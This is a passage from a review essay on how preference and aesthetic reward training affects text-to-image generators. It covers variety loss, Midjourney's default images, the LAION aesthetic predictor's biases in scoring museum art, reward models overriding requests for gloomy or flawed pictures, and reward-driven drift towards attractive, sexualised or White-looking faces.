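More variety can also mean worse pictures. CADS, a sampling method that needs no training, raised the DreamSim distance of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.748 to 0.781 but lowered its reward from 0.265 to 0.232. Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, and removing those improves the images.

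### Changing how the generator learns

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the divergence that reinforcement learning minimises. Reinforcement learning compares the generator with an ideal distribution by averaging over the generator's own pictures, so it barely penalises the generator for leaving out a good kind of picture altogether. Averaging over samples from the ideal distribution instead penalises omissions heavily. To do this, their method, DAV, alternates between searching for high-scoring pictures, by trying several candidates at each denoising step, and training the generator to imitate what the search found.

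GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that the direction matters so much. They argue that with weak regularisation the ideal distribution is itself concentrated, so covering all of it restores little variety.

The results for DAV partly fit both views. Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic score. The LPIPS figures are averages over all pictures.

| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS distance | ImageReward |
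|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search only, weights unchanged) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAV beat DDPO and DRaFT on all three measures but lost variety. DAS, which only searches while generating each picture, matched DRaFT's aesthetic score and lost no variety. Searching seems safer for users who can wait longer for each picture. However, DAV scored higher than DAS on aesthetics, and the generator it produces can then make pictures without searching.

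In the test with a limited number of reward queries, SQDF, the soft-Q method of Kang and colleagues, had an LPIPS distance of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for the earlier backpropagation method with almost the same aesthetic score. SQDF also stores past pictures and trains on them again, so that rare good ones aren't forgotten. In an ablation on the aesthetic score, removing this store lowered the LPIPS distance only from 0.56 to 0.55, so most of SQDF's advantage must come from elsewhere. Removing the fast model that predicts finished pictures raised the LPIPS distance to 0.59, but the aesthetic score fell from 7.87 to 7.10. Less training almost always leaves more variety, so comparing the variety of two generators means little unless they are equally good.

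Images from two methods should count as equally good when people like them equally, but the main results for DRIFT, perceptual entropy, DAV and SQDF measure preference with reward models. A direct test would be to save many checkpoints from each method, find two that tie in blind votes, and compare their variety. Chen and colleagues came closest to this test, since people preferred D²-Align's pictures and also judged them more varied. The evidence for the other remedies shows that they keep more variety at a given reward-model score.

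### Midjourney's default images

In Midjourney, unrelated prompts sometimes produce nearly the same picture. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* calls these default images. The researchers first provoked them on purpose with 130 prompts that the generator was unlikely to understand, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and Finnish and Tagalog words. They used the same random seed throughout, so the starting noise didn't change. Among the 520 pictures they found ten recurring images, one of them a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

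They then collected 757,728 user-made pictures from 189,432 short prompts, dated between July 2022 and March 2025. A program grouped pictures with similar CLIP vectors and discarded every group whose prompts shared words or meaning. This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 pictures, a little under 5% of the collection. The median group had five pictures. The researchers warn against reading the percentage as a rate for Midjourney as a whole, because they kept only prompts of up to about 25 characters. Longer prompts usually contain a word that the generator recognizes, and that word determines the picture.

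This is a loss of variety across prompts, and it can occur even when a single prompt still produces varied images. One uninterpretable prompt could produce several different default images, depending on the seed. Prompts could also still change the style. Adding "in the style of cubism" gave a Cubist version of the same motif.

The study doesn't show that user feedback caused any of this. The researchers had no access to Midjourney's weights or training data, and they didn't compare versions from before and after preference training. Their explanation is that the generator falls back on common visual patterns when a prompt contains no useful information. A generator with no preference training could do the same, particularly in the first experiment, where the starting noise was identical and the prompts carried almost no information. The default images still appeared in that experiment with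 Midjourney's stylize control set to 0. This is slight evidence against the beautifying effect as the cause, but the setting doesn't undo earlier training.

Feedback could still influence which picture becomes the default. Midjourney has said that its community's preferences fill in whatever a prompt leaves open, which is everything when the prompt is an invented word. In a survey, 48 people rated their satisfaction with default images at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.6 for images that matched their prompts. If the default images exist because people voted for similar pictures, those people weren't judging them as answers to these prompts.

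### Whether people's work becomes more alike

A narrower generator makes different users' pictures more alike when they leave the same details unspecified. In the bicycle example, two people who type "a bicycle" get the same medium 38% of the time from the base model and 95% of the time after training with β = 0.25. People who ask for a particular medium avoid this if the generator can still produce it when asked. The loss of variety across all users' pictures therefore depends on how much people specify as well as on the generator.

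In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. After artists took up text-to-image tools, the subjects of their works became less novel on average over time, although their most novel subjects became more so. Visual style became less novel by both measures. This is evidence that pictures became more alike in appearance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Strong guidance and users copying one another's prompts also make pictures more alike, and changing the reward would not prevent the copying.

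## Unconventional art and prompts that ask for it

Most people who type "a bicycle" don't want a blurred or gloomy picture of one, so a filter or reward that marks such pictures down usually serves them well. But a few users do want such a picture, and many celebrated artists made work that their contemporaries thought ugly.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is useful for studying how learned aesthetic preferences affect art, because developers have used it to select training pictures and Black and colleagues used it as a reward. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on two large art collections and traced where its ratings came from.

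### Whose ratings the predictor learned from

LAION is a German non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets for training AI. Its founder, Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that the predictor estimates how much people would say they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. It learned from three collections, for which Taylor and colleagues give these figures:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
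|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 photographs | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 26,730 pictures from the web |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Most images in Simulacra and LAION-Logos have a rating from only one person. These two collections supplied 40% of the training images, and no more than 312 people set their target scores. The 50 most active Simulacra volunteers gave 87.4% of that collection's ratings. Schuhmann included each collection once, so if every image had equal weight, one volunteer's rating of a Simulacra picture counted as much as the average of 210 votes on an AVA photograph.

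The raters also had similar backgrounds. Simulacra's documentation warns that its volunteers were mostly western and educated, and that their taste would lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. For *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active reviewers on the photography site. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.

AVA's voters judged how good a photograph was for a contest's theme, such as skyscapes, which is not quite what the predictor is supposed to estimate. The researchers who compiled AVA found that contests on themes like fear drew lower scores, so a model trained on the raw scores may learn to rate frightening pictures as bad. They also found that the photographs voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann trained on the average vote, which does not show how much voters disagreed.

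Schuhmann tried several networks and kept the simplest:

score = w · v + b

where v is CLIP's list of numbers for the image, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. An image scores higher the further it lies in one fixed direction in CLIP's space. If CLIP records blur in the same way for every picture, blur costs a dreamlike seascape as many points as a passport photograph. Other networks had slightly smaller errors, but Schuhmann preferred the pictures that this one ranked highest. He chose the mixture of training data by eye too, according to a video that Taylor and colleagues found through an old chat message. They conclude that the predictor follows one man's taste. That goes too far, because he was choosing among models that all learned from other people's ratings.

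The developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on images that scored 5 or more, about 600 million of the 2.37 billion with English captions. Buschek and Thorp say that Midjourney tuned its model on the same images, though Schuhmann's account mentions only Stable Diffusion.

LAION has acknowledged that the ratings were limited. In *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky announced a plan to collect more ratings from the Stable Horde, a crowdsourced image-generation community. More ratings would reduce the influence of any single rater, but the new raters would again be AI enthusiasts.

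### Museum art and the problem of objects

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, a score researchers often treat as the threshold for a high-quality image. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. None of the 177 came from the departments that hold African, Islamic and Egyptian art.

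The low total is not a sign that the predictor undervalues museum art in general. About 0.07% of the museum's images reached 6.5, compared with 0.026% of LAION's web pictures with English captions. The differences between departments are more informative:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
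| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues read these results as an "imperial gaze", a judgment of the world's art by white, western taste. But many of the low-scoring departments hold mostly three-dimensional objects, which museums usually photograph alone against a plain background. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median as African, ancient American and Oceanian art. Greek and Roman art, revered in the West for centuries, has the lowest median of all. If the African, American and Oceanian images had scored 6.5 or higher as often as the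 European objects did, the expected number of such images would be 0.16, so finding none is no surprise. Islamic art scored 6 or higher more than three times as often as the European objects did.

The researchers acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern. Their better evidence for a cultural bias comes from the Asian Art department. It holds Chinese and Indian paintings as well as Japanese prints, yet the only non-western artists whose work scored 6.5 or higher were Japanese. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the 177 top-scoring images. To measure the bias properly, researchers would have to compare works of the same kind, such as paintings with paintings or bronzes with bronzes.

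A cut-off at 5 would exclude more than half of the Egyptian and Islamic images from a generator's training data but keep more than half of the European paintings. The generator would then have fewer Egyptian and Islamic works to learn from, even if the predictor gave them low scores because of their grey backgrounds.

The second collection, WikiArt, mostly avoids the problem of objects. Its 81,444 works are mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The median score was 5.89 for Impressionist works, 5.87 for Realist works, 5.50 for Cubist works and 4.96 for Abstract Expressionist works. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Of the 384 works by Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who painted French street scenes, 376 scored 6.5 or more. Only one of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Andy Warhol's or Salvador Dalí's did.

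The predictor seems to favour recognisable scenes, particularly landscapes, streets and people. Taylor and colleagues suggest calling it a measure of photorealism, but that doesn't quite fit, since Impressionist paintings and Hokusai's prints don't look like photographs. The large share of contest photographs in its training data is a likely cause of the preference, but confirming this would require retraining the predictor on other people's ratings and scoring the same art again. The audit also found that a high cut-off favours images whose web captions mention women over those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

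### Asking for a bad picture

The LAION predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so it cannot distinguish deliberate blur from accidental blur. Most newer reward models do receive it, and could in principle score blur highly when the prompt asks for it. *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The team later developed it into a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026).

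The researchers took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four qualities that VisionReward's guidelines describe as bad, such as dim light, clashing colours or a gloomy mood, and had a language model work them into a new prompt. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. The AI model Qwen3-VL judged which picture matched the altered prompt better, and the researchers dropped the ties. A reward model was correct if it gave that picture the higher score for the altered prompt.

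| Scorer | Correct |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2 | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP succeeded without preference training, which suggests that the prompts were not too complicated for the networks behind several of these reward models. HPSv3 did worse than chance, usually giving the higher score to the picture that ignored the request.

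Qwen3-VL's judgments seem reliable enough. Eighteen people labelled 40 images between them, and Qwen3-VL matched their average answer 92% of the time once ties were removed. A larger weakness is that the picture made from the altered prompt was the right answer in nearly every pair, as the paper's other accuracy figures imply. A scorer that favoured flawed pictures regardless of the prompt would have done very well. A stricter test would score each pair against both prompts and count how often the higher-scoring picture changed.

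PickScore was trained entirely on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, yet it did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, which complicates the claim that preference training causes this failure. Different instructions may explain why PickScore and HPSv2 differ, since Pick-a-Pic users judged pictures for their own prompts, while HPSv2's annotators were told to put looks before relevance.

### What the trained generators drew

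Guo and colleagues also compared generators with versions that had received more preference training. Xue and colleagues trained DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev, on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Wang and colleagues trained PrefFlux mainly to follow complex prompts. The table gives average HPSv3 scores for pictures made from the ordinary caption and from the altered prompt. Both kinds are scored against the ordinary caption, so a generator that follows the altered prompt should score much lower on the pictures made from it.

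| Generator | Picture from the ordinary caption | Picture from the altered prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5, an aesthetically tuned relative | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, trained on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
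| The same, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux gives the clearest support for the thesis. Even when the prompt asked for flaws, its pictures scored higher than FLUX.1-dev's ordinary ones. In evaluations with Qwen3-VL, about 64% of the pictures DanceFlux made from altered prompts matched those prompts no better than their ordinary counterparts did. Its training reward included CLIP, which recognises such requests well, but this was not enough to offset the effect of HPSv2.1.

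The evidence from the other pairs is less consistent. Playground's drop was slightly larger than Stable Diffusion XL's, although its flawed pictures still had higher HPSv3 scores. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore greatly raised the HPSv3 scores of the flawed pictures, but the share that Qwen3-VL counted as successes did not fall significantly. This may be because PickScore usually rewards the requested flaw, so training on it does less to make the generator ignore the request. The lenient success measure could also explain it. A picture succeeds if it matches the altered prompt even slightly better than the ordinary one, so a light shadow could pass when the prompt asked for deep gloom.

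Nano Banana, Google's closed generator, had by far the largest drop. Its ordinary pictures scored about the same as FLUX.1-dev's, so a generator can make conventionally attractive images and still be able to draw unattractive ones on request. Google's training data and methods may differ in many ways from those of the other generators, and the comparison doesn't show which differences matter.

Most of the differences between a base model and its aesthetically trained version were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.00001. The prompts in these comparisons asked for several flaws in one picture. A trained generator may have less trouble with more ordinary requests, such as film grain or motion blur.

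### Unhappy faces

Mood is a better test of the wider claim, because sadness in a picture is not a technical fault. Guo and colleagues took pictures of happy faces and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness. They then asked each scorer, with a prompt for the negative emotion, to choose between the two versions. These are the shares of correct choices:

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
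| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. In one example, the happy face scored 14.6 and the frightened one 10.6. Because the face is otherwise the same, differences in subject and composition can't explain much of this. Editing faults might explain some of it, and editing angry faces into happy ones as well would show how much. DanceFlux tended to draw neutral or happy faces when the prompt asked for negative emotions.

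The researchers also tried prompts for social criticism, on themes such as war, pollution and censorship. DanceFlux produced more polished scenes than FLUX Krea, a related model tuned to a single team's taste, and scored higher on HPSv3 in all 20 pairs with reported scores. However, FLUX Krea started from a different version of FLUX, so DanceFlux's training doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Real photographs and paintings

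Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, ghostly figures or other imperfections. HPSv3 ranked these below the output of many AI generators. About 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a dataset of rated paintings, also scored well below AI images, and some reward models placed them behind early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, with a standard deviation of 3.0, while Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, although the prompt asked for Fauvism, the movement of unnatural colour that the painting helped to start.

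A reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so these gaps are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. To find out whether HPSv3 undervalues Matisse, researchers would have to test whether it gives a higher score to a more conventional picture made for the same prompt.

Guo and colleagues argue that low scores will discourage generators from producing these styles. Under group-relative training, a low average has no such effect if all the pictures in a group are equally Fauvist. But if some are less Fauvist and HPSv3 scores them higher, training will push the generator away from the style a little each time. Fauvist pictures are likely to be outscored most often when the prompt leaves the style open, because they are then compared with glossier ones.

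### From plural taste to a wronged user

Guo and colleagues argue from these experiments that training a generator on a single reward score wrongs some users. They reason that people's tastes differ but a single score encodes the majority's taste, so training on it makes the generator override users' explicit requests.

The claim that tastes differ has good support. Annotators often disagree about which of two competent pictures is better, and many philosophers doubt that one correct standard exists. *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall) connects this doubt to Kant's idea of disinterested judgment and to a feminist argument that supposedly objective standards of beauty tend to be biased.

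Tastes also change over time. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. The paper calls this the Salon Effect, after the official exhibition whose jury rejected many painters. It adds that every movement that overturned an entrenched taste, such as Impressionism or Cubism, was rejected at first. That is nearly true by definition, since a movement that fit the established taste would not have overturned it. Most rejected pictures never became famous, so a low score is poor evidence that a picture is ahead of its time. The paper also argues that styles develop in response to particular materials, technologies and beliefs, and that a model trained on finished works can copy a style's appearance without the reasons behind it. If so,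 removing the reward model would not be enough to produce a new movement. The paper proposes that the human user supply the constraints to which a new style could respond.

Any model trained on pooled votes does encode the majority's taste in its score, and filtering out annotators who disagree, as the HPDv3 team did, strengthens the effect. But this doesn't mean the reward must override a minority's request, because a majority can still recognise what somebody else asked for. If a prompt requests a blurred cyclist, people who dislike blur can agree that the blurred picture is the better answer. A single score could learn this from enough such prompts and suitable instructions, and PickScore's result suggests that it partly can.

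Whether training overrides requests therefore has to be tested for each reward and each generator. It clearly does for DanceFlux, does so at most weakly for the PickScore version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and mostly does not for Nano Banana.

Guo and colleagues say that developers who rule out some images in advance take away the user's chance to object, and they call this "aesthetic authoritarianism". Showing that a tool fails to do what its user wants is also not enough to support that moral conclusion. They suspect that companies are protecting their reputations, but the experiments contain no evidence about motives. Their comparison with editing software is more persuasive. People would find it absurd if a photo editor refused to blur a picture, and a generator that ignores a request for blur has a similar defect. The defect is more serious when users have no alternative. A user who can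 switch to a generator that follows the prompt loses some time, but if every available generator had learned from the same kind of reward, that user would lose a way of expressing grief or anger.

### Value capture

The ICML poster by Guo and colleagues also describes reducing aesthetics to one reward score as value capture, because the goal shifts from making beautiful images to making images that score highly. The term comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose *Value Capture* (2024) sets three conditions for it. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Its surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit and usually simplified version of some value, such as a number. The agent then lets that version dominate its decisions without adapting it. Nguyen gives the example of two friends on holiday in Europe who turned down the opera because it would not add to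 the step counts on their Fitbits. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that technologies as well as institutions can have this effect.

A generator doesn't fit this definition well, because it had no richer values for the reward to replace. Its developers fit it better, since Nguyen's account covers groups as well as individuals. But he excludes people who use a number as a stand-in and revise or drop it when it stops serving what they care about. Ban and colleagues did this when they examined their generator's failures and changed the reward. Schuhmann went further by keeping a model with larger errors because he preferred the pictures it selected.

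Nguyen's idea of application capture, in which people still describe their values in rich terms but use the metric whenever they judge a particular case, is closer to what can go wrong in research. Taylor and colleagues cite a study that defined the aesthetics of generated images as the percentage that scored above 6.5 on the LAION predictor. Using such a measure once is not capture, but it would be if researchers kept trusting the percentage after seeing that the pictures had got worse.

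### Reversed alignment

Guo and colleagues use "reversed alignment" to describe people adjusting to suit a model, instead of the model being adjusted to suit them. Someone who asks for decay or grief and gets a glossy picture may gradually learn to ask for what the generator does well. Polished images may also fill people's feeds until they seem normal. People with that taste would then supply the votes used to train the next reward model, which would push the next generator further toward polished images.

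Both are plausible, but the experiments test generators and reward models, not users. There are also signs that people resist the polished look. Midjourney's users missed the look of older versions, and raters in the study by Shen, Li and colleagues strongly favoured a version of FLUX that looked less artificial. These reactions would be hard to explain if exposure always made people like the polished look more. A study could test the idea by randomly assigning people to use DanceFlux or FLUX.1-dev for several weeks, then comparing their prompts and their choices among pictures made by neither generator.

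### A default and an override

A generator has to fill in whatever a prompt leaves out, so some default is unavoidable. Suppose 70% of the people who type "a bicycle" would prefer a photograph and 30% a woodcut. Always producing a photograph pleases 70% of them, whereas choosing at random in the same proportions pleases only 58%. A default that most people like is a reasonable choice for a tool that shows one picture. It is harder to justify for a tool that shows four at once, as Midjourney does, because four independent choices in those proportions include the medium the user prefers about 92% of the time.

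An override occurs when a user asks for a woodcut and gets a photograph. The majority's preference doesn't matter in that case, because the user has said what they want. Guo and colleagues consider the objection that pleasing the majority by default is a practical design choice. They reply that a minority's experience shouldn't be sacrificed to the majority's, and that supporting unusual requests doesn't make ordinary pictures worse. Nano Banana is good evidence for the second point. But both replies are mainly arguments against overrides, and their central demand, that following instructions should come before general taste, is compatible with pleasing the majority by default.

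Guo and colleagues accept overriding a prompt for safety when the image would target or endanger people, but not when it would merely be bleak or grotesque. They don't consider a war scene dangerous if it shows suffering in order to condemn it, but an annotator who ticks a box for psychological discomfort may treat it as dangerous.

The hardest cases are prompts that imply a look without explicitly asking for it. "My grandfather's last winter" doesn't mention dim light or muted colour, but a bright, cheerful picture would probably miss the point. That picture would still pass an automatic check for the qualities named in the prompt. Pick-a-Pic's method of asking the person who wrote the prompt to judge the images is better suited to such cases.

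Taylor and colleagues recommend describing an image's qualities, such as photorealism or motion blur, without treating any of them as good in itself. For explicit requests, this is a practical alternative to a single measure of beauty. VisionReward already uses separate questions about brightness, clarity and mood, but its weights are fixed. A developer could keep those weights for open prompts and reverse the one for brightness when the user asks for a dark picture. Training would then reward the generator for drawing a dark bicycle on request, without changing its default of a bright one.

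## Faces, bodies, gender and race

When a picture shows a person, the reward score may depend on traits such as the person's apparent age or skin tone. If younger or paler faces score higher in portraits that are equally sharp and fit the prompt equally well, a generator trained on that score will produce such faces more often than before.

### How people rank portraits

Mannering and colleagues tested whether this starts with human judges. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness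 and familiarity.

The main test uses only the two real photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated images can't affect it. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when the wording was about fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when it was about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Faces that people found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

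People predictably prefer attractive faces when asked about their taste. The fidelity result matters more because those participants were supposed to judge how well the image was made. But they rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and ranking a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive. Attractiveness ratings from a separate group would remove this doubt.

The researchers then used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard. They matched less attractive real photographs (average rating 34.1) against more attractive generated faces (67.9) and ran the Elo calculation 10,000 times. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. A straight line through the two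 results would put generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so in these match-ups attractiveness mattered far more than whether the face was real.

Mannering and colleagues chose the match-ups to expose a weakness, and they warn that the simulation doesn't measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard. Arena voters also compare images without faces, such as posters, landscapes and bicycles.

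### Which faces score higher

To test reward models, the same team took 100 portraits and used a program to change one labelled attribute at a time, such as pale skin or a moustache. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the prompt "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly each model's scores correlated with the "attractive" edit and with some other edits.

| Scorer | "Attractive" | Other strong correlations |
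|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |
| LAION predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |

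Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of every preference-trained model except ImageReward. Three of them also gave clearly lower scores to heavier faces. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are retrained versions of CLIP, which lacks this pattern, so they probably learned it from people's choices. Only CLIP is a proper control, because the LAION predictor, which the study also treats as a control without preference data, learned from human ratings.

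ImageReward's annotators rated relevance and fidelity before ranking the images. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this drew the annotators' attention to image quality, which would fit the user study, where the fidelity wording had a smaller effect.

An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also change its age, its makeup or the quality of the image, so the team scored unedited photographs with HPSv3. In each of two collections, the scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, which accounts for about 12% of their variation. For portraits from five current and older generators, scored with the detailed prompts that produced them, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across four reward models. Attractiveness therefore has a modest effect on the score of an ordinary portrait.

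### Asking for an unattractive face

Optimisation can turn a modest effect into a large one. Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used the noise-optimisation method ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate network, trained on people's ratings of real faces, estimated attractiveness from 0 to 1. The generators initially followed the prompt, but raising the score made the faces more attractive. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps on PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 on SDXL-Turbo.

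HPSv2.1 seems to give more weight to an attractive face than to the word "unattractive". In a smaller test with 100 images per prompt, optimisation made faces more attractive whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face.

The team also tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp and a small generator of celebrity faces on PickScore with DRaFT. Predicted attractiveness rose in both over three rounds of training. The scores also became less spread out, though partly because the scale ends at 1. The network that measured attractiveness agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, but random errors at that rate couldn't produce a rise from 0.15 to 0.87.

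### Sexualised images and changes of race

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to study what else changes when a score rises. Their first set of prompts described a man or woman, sometimes of a stated race, in one of 35 everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. They used a classifier to detect sexual content before and after optimisation, and another program to measure how much of the visible person was bare skin.

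PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. It also increased the skin measure 2.3 times as much for women as for men. No other reward raised either measure as much. The researchers' examples include people losing their clothes and taking up sexualised poses, although nothing in the prompts called for either.

The Pick-a-Pic votes may explain this, because the app's filters missed some of the sexual images its users made. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier research that found sexual abuse imagery of children in the dataset. PickScore could have learned from users who wanted sexual pictures and applied that preference to images of a woman holding a book. Testing this would require removing the sexual pairs, retraining PickScore and repeating the experiment.

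Each prompt in the second set named one of 15 occupations and left race and gender open. A fast generator asked for "a doctor" rarely produces a Black woman, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce one. They did the same for Asian, Black, Latino and White men and women, then optimised each picture for a reward.

Of the subjects who didn't look White at the start, 76% looked White after optimisation with ImageReward, 89% after optimisation with HPS, and 36% after optimisation with plain CLIP. The overwhelming majority of subjects who looked White at the start still did afterwards.

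The direction of the reward must affect this drift, because Asian, Black and Latino subjects kept their apparent race much better when the researchers minimised the score instead of maximising it. Part of the drift could still come from the generator. Noise that took hundreds of search steps to find may be unusual, and ReNO penalises unusual noise, so the picture might return to the generator's default whatever the reward.

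The exact percentages are less reliable. People in generated pictures have no actual race or gender, so the researchers measured their resemblance to real people. They averaged CLIP's representations of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender, and gave each generated picture the label of the closest average. HPS is a retrained CLIP, so optimising for it could move a picture towards the "White" average without an equal change in the face. Brighter lighting, which HPS tends to score higher, might have the same effect. The researchers could have asked people to check a sample of the labels.

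The percentages are also not a fair ranking of reward models, because ReNO's default settings weight each reward differently. The study used three fast, distilled generators and optimised single pictures instead of training a generator, so its figures don't predict what the same rewards would do to a full-size generator in training.

In a second part of the study, which involved no optimisation, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the prompt was "a photo of a dishonest person". This looks more like a general preference for White faces than a stereotype about honesty. VQAScore, a measure of prompt fit, did show a stereotype, ranking White subjects highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. Some of the matched pictures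 also differ in earrings or background, but the pattern held across several collections.

### Towards women or towards men

The two studies seem to disagree about which way gender shifts. When Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 PixArt-α faces for HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Training the celebrity-face generator on PickScore also made faces younger and more often female, and it commonly turned non-White faces White. By contrast, Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men, and optimising for CLIP turned more than 26%.

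Much of the conflict disappears when the results are matched by reward model. In the face-editing test, CLIP's score fell with heavy makeup and lipstick and rose as a face became more male, while ImageReward's score fell with necklaces. Both results fit a drift towards men. PickScore rose with lipstick, and attractiveness was the strongest influence on both PickScore and HPSv2.1. If the people who labelled CelebA called young women attractive more often than anyone else, raising either score would tend to produce young women.

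The prompts also differ, since "a photo of a pilot" might give a reason to expect a man and "a photo of a face" does not. In the matched pictures, reward models scored men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. They also scored men higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, but did not score women higher for mostly male jobs. Job titles had much less effect when the picture showed a uniform or a workplace, perhaps because these were better evidence of the occupation than the person's gender.

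HPS ranked White men above White women in the matched pictures, yet optimising for HPSv2.1 made faces female. The difference in prompts might explain this too. Running all the rewards on both sets of prompts, with the same generator and classifier, would show whether it does.

### Training data, votes and optimisation

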